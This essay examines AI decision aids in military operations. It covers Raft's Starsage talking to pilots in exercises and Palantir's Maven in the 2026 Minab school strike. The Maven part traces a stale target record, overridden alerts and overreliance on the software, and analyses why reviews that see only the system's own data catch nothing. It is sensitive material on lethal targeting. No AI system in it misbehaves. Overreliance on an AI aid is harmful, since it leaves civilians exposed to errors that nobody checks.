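Starsage, a system from the American company Raft, takes on another part of the battle manager's job, talking to pilots during a mission. In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s used it in a joint Air Force and Navy exercise. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes what happened:

- The pilots checked in with Starsage, which compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to begin.
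- When pilots later asked about threats, Starsage analysed its sensor feed and gave a "picture call", a short spoken summary of where enemy aircraft are and how they are grouped. It reported one group of five.
- A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could have Starsage call that person if they wanted human direction.

In these exchanges, Starsage gathered and analysed information and let the pilots decide what to do. The headline of Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) therefore overstates Starsage's role, and the article itself describes pilots confirming that they were on track and getting faster reports of enemy aircraft. Although the pilots were real, the sensor feed was simulated, so Starsage did not have to pick out five aircraft from the noise and gaps of a live radar picture.

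Most of the other performance claims come from Raft. The company says Starsage took part in the first DASH, where it identified and responded to hostile formations in under two seconds with a 99% success rate, also on simulated data. The success rate does not measure how often Starsage labelled friendly aircraft as hostile, the kind of error that misled the Patriot crews.

In an earlier exercise, Starsage communicated with Air Force control units in Guam and Nevada over live radios and with pilots through a simulation network. Raft reports that people found its speech almost flawless despite poor audio. Understanding speech over a noisy radio is an achievement, and a useful one because a pilot in combat would much rather talk than type, but clear speech is not evidence that the information is correct.

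Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that a human battle manager has to help several pilots, while each pilot could have their own Starsage agent. Pilots would then wait less for help, but they would lose one benefit of a shared battle manager, who can notice when two pilots are about to go after the same target. The agents would have to share their plans with each other to detect that overlap.

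Mishra also claimed that the Washington collision of January 2025 "never would have happened" if the FAA had owned this technology. A system tracking both aircraft might well have detected the danger sooner. But another radio transmission could block a spoken warning from Starsage, just as one blocked part of the controller's instruction that night.

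## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

US forces already use software in war that is similar to the battle-planning tools the Air Force tests in simulations. Maven Smart System, from the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff choose targets and the weapons to use on them. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to prepare the opening strikes of the US-Israeli war on Iran. On the first day, 28 February 2026, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

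The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). What the public knows about it comes mostly from unnamed officials, whose accounts do not fully agree.

### What Maven takes in and recommends

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon programme to help analysts cope with more drone video than they could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research centre, shows that it now covers all four functions that a machine can take over:

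- Gathering: it puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
- Analysing: computer-vision models, which use machine learning, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.
- Choosing: once an operator selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
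- Carrying out: the operator can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the human process around the software. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Maven is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so the reviewers mostly see what Maven has assembled.

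### Accuracy, staffing and speed

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from old Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have presumably improved since, but the newer public claims are about speed rather than accuracy.

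The staffing claim comes from exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. CSET found that the corps matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. CSIS puts the corps's targeting cell at about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq War cell that set the standard. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures the cell's efficiency, not how often it chose the wrong target.

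More recently, CSIS called the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also reported an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times faster. CSIS gives no method or error rate for either estimate.

More accurate object detection would not have saved the school, because even a perfect detector would have correctly identified it as a building. Whether a building is a lawful target depends on who uses it, which a single image may not show.

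An earlier case shows the same gap between detecting an object and identifying it. In 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relays Barakat's account that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, people drew the wrong conclusion about a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

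Shabibi also analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so comparing the years before and after it arrived cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign. The same secrecy makes it hard for the military's supporters to show that Maven made strikes more precise.

### How the school stayed on the target list

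The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report, says a fence separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

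In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Nobody passed the remark to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. The Los Angeles Times reported these details, citing people familiar with the investigation, in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

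The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, described its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency sent CENTCOM a record before the war that still labelled the school a military target, and that CENTCOM officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike. When such a record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery.

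In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to settle the targets. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried, that staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work of preparing a target list, which had taken hours in earlier wars.

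CNN's sources say commanders also set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that records were out of date (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). A Bulgarian summary of the same report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could be added to the strike list. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified.

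The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams did not review the site either. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the site went unreviewed partly because of these cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the group in planning. CENTCOM later refilled a handful of the posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

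The missiles hit during morning lessons, between about 10:00 and 10:45. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, while Just Security reports three strikes on the compound.

Estimates of the death toll range from about 156 to nearly 200. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name and grouped them into families, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian officials told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. State media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The Airwars figure is the best-supported minimum because it is based on named victims.

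Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the first stages of the military's damage review pointed to American responsibility within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. An official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The investigator, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a report in April.

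In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### Old records, software or haste

Former officers who spoke to Albergotti blame the people who gathered the intelligence and kept the target lists. The label was wrong long before anyone entered it into Maven, and the military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

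Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of a system designed to search for such evidence, but the AI that CENTCOM had processed the site without anyone noticing the problem. The former officers explain how the error began, but not why nobody caught it during planning.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Someone who expected a warning would take its absence as a sign that the record was sound, which is how omission errors happen.

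Palantir responds that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users' understanding of what such tools do often differs from the contract.

Even if Palantir is right about the contract and the software worked exactly as specified, as the Patriot's did when it classified a Tornado as a missile, the design may not have suited its users. A map that merges more than 150 data sources gives the impression that the sources have been compared with each other. If they had not been, each target should have shown when a person last verified it and from what evidence. Whether Maven showed this for Minab is not public.

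CNN's account doesn't fit well with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning. If the alerts existed, the problem was that commanders overrode them for what two sources called "expediency". That would be underreliance on a correct warning, and telling people to trust software less would make such underreliance worse.

Both accounts could still be true. The published reports do not make clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven or in an earlier system. If they appeared earlier, a commander might have approved the record despite them, and staff who later saw it in Maven without an alert might have assumed that it had passed a check. Investigators presumably have a log of what each person saw on screen, which would resolve this.

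The commanders' decision is easier to understand if the alerts were common. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so many records may have carried an alert, most of them for real military sites. In that case, the alerts would have done little to help commanders identify which target was a school.

But checking them all might have been feasible. If 500 of 1,000 targets carried an alert, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to look at a recent image and search for each site online, the job would take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour day for 17 analysts. Fully updating a target takes far longer. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, the critical information alone took more than a year. For the Minab strike, commanders only needed to know whether civilians were now using the building.

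Analysts had reviewed the building several times in peacetime, so haste alone doesn't explain the error. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new evidence. CENTCOM vetted targets before the operation. During vetting, officials are supposed to review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. They must have left the building out of that process or failed to identify it as a school.

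### Checking a record against itself

More reviewers would not have helped if they all looked at the same record. The official database holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a building wrongly recorded there as a naval facility would probably be missing from the no-strike list. A reviewer who compared the two lists would find no conflict.

As with the approval of battle plans, a review lowers the share of wrong targets only if it stops them more often than right ones. If the reviewer sees only the system's own data, a target with a wrong record looks just like one with a correct record, so the review leaves that share unchanged. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that a reviewer with a recent photograph would stop 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones.

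| Review (hypothetical) | Wrong targets approved, out of 10 | Right targets held back, out of 990 | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person sees only the system's record | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Three people in turn see only that record | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| One person also studies a recent photograph | 2 | About 20 | 0.2% |

The process in the second row achieves nothing, although three signatures on every target make it look careful. Only a separate source of information can help, as with the shared errors that limit the value of an operator's check in certification.

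A separate source may have been available at Minab. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. The football pitch and play markings were already visible in 2018. If the imagery covered the school in enough detail, it showed these features, and either nobody studied it or the label "naval facility" influenced how officials interpreted it. The crew of the *Vincennes* had likewise misread correct altitude data once they believed they were facing a fighter.

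One remedy would be to have an analyst describe a building from a recent image before seeing its classification. Software could then compare the description with the database and send any disagreement to a second person. This would take only minutes longer per target than approving a label.

### What 86 seconds leaves out

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. That rate of strikes doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start long before the first missile is launched. Albergotti's sources say that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance, and that people would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

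The average review time depends on the number of reviewers and the hours they have:

**review time per target = (reviewers × hours each) / targets**

If 100 reviewers worked ten hours each, 1,000 targets could each get an hour of review. Ten reviewers working the same hours could give each target six minutes, or 90 seconds per specialist if four had to check every target in turn. All of these are consistent with the same strike rate, and the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or how long they spent on each target.

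The rate after the first day may be more worrying. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, or roughly 400 a day after the opening attack. That is slower, but staff had decades to build the opening list and only days or hours to process any targets they found during the war.

The time needed to prepare target lists reportedly fell from hours to several minutes. This work included judging how each target served the aims of the operation. The time saved could make strikes safer if staff spent it looking at new imagery, but the officials' account suggests that it went toward meeting a compressed schedule instead.

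Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Neither gives a measured review time, so the disagreement is unresolved.

### What the language model did

Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, supplied Maven's language functions at the time of the strike. Early commentary blamed Claude for the strike, partly because the press had just reported its use in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Most later accounts describe its role as a supporting one. Defense One calls it an add-on that makes the system easier to use, and Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest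 for intelligence officers.

Military Times describes a larger role, in which Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS says language models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Both accounts could describe what the system can do rather than what CENTCOM used it for in February.

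Published accounts neither show nor rule out that Claude handled the Minab record. It is also unclear whether a language model's ranking, another algorithm or a planner's choice put the site on the list for the first day. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Months later, other officials described overreliance on Maven. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because people can rely too heavily on a model that is working properly.

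Whether the model summarised information or chose targets may matter less than it seems, because a summary of the old record would have repeated the wrong classification in clear, confident prose. A lawyer or commander reading it would have had another document that agreed with the database. The model could have helped if someone had asked it to look for evidence against the classification and given it access to open sources. Whether it had such access on a classified network is unknown.

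### The changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a September Bloomberg report. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

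Checking targets against open-source information is the most valuable of these changes because that information does not come from the old database. The Minab school had its own website, which an automated search could have found. The check will be weaker for a village clinic with no online presence. An enemy could also invent a school to protect a barracks, so a flagged target should get a closer look rather than be removed automatically.

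Staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence when that apparently wasn't one of its functions. Now that it is, they have more reason to trust the intelligence on a target without a flag. Suppose 10 records are wrong, and staff working alone would catch three. If the new check flags eight, and staff act on every flag but stop looking at the rest, they miss two errors instead of seven, even though they depend completely on the software. But if the check flags only two, the same habit leaves eight errors, one more than staff would miss without it.

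Whether the changes help therefore depends on how many wrong records the software catches, a figure the Pentagon has not published. It could measure this by planting records it knows are wrong, including some for sites with little online presence, and counting how many Maven flags and how many of the rest staff find. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the legal duty to verify a target should extend to the accuracy and reliability of the AI aid. Such a test would be one way to meet that duty.

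More flags won't help if commanders override them to save time, as CNN's sources say they did in February. A stricter rule would keep a flagged target off the list until somebody had checked it against new evidence and recorded the result. This would slow an opening attack, perhaps by a day, and commanders who want surprise would resist it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them.

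Maven also cannot correct MIDB, the official database. If Maven flags a school and staff drop that target, the old classification stays in MIDB until a person changes it, and the next planner could again see the site listed as a naval facility. The analyst's 2019 remark was also correct, but it was in a system that the people choosing targets did not use.
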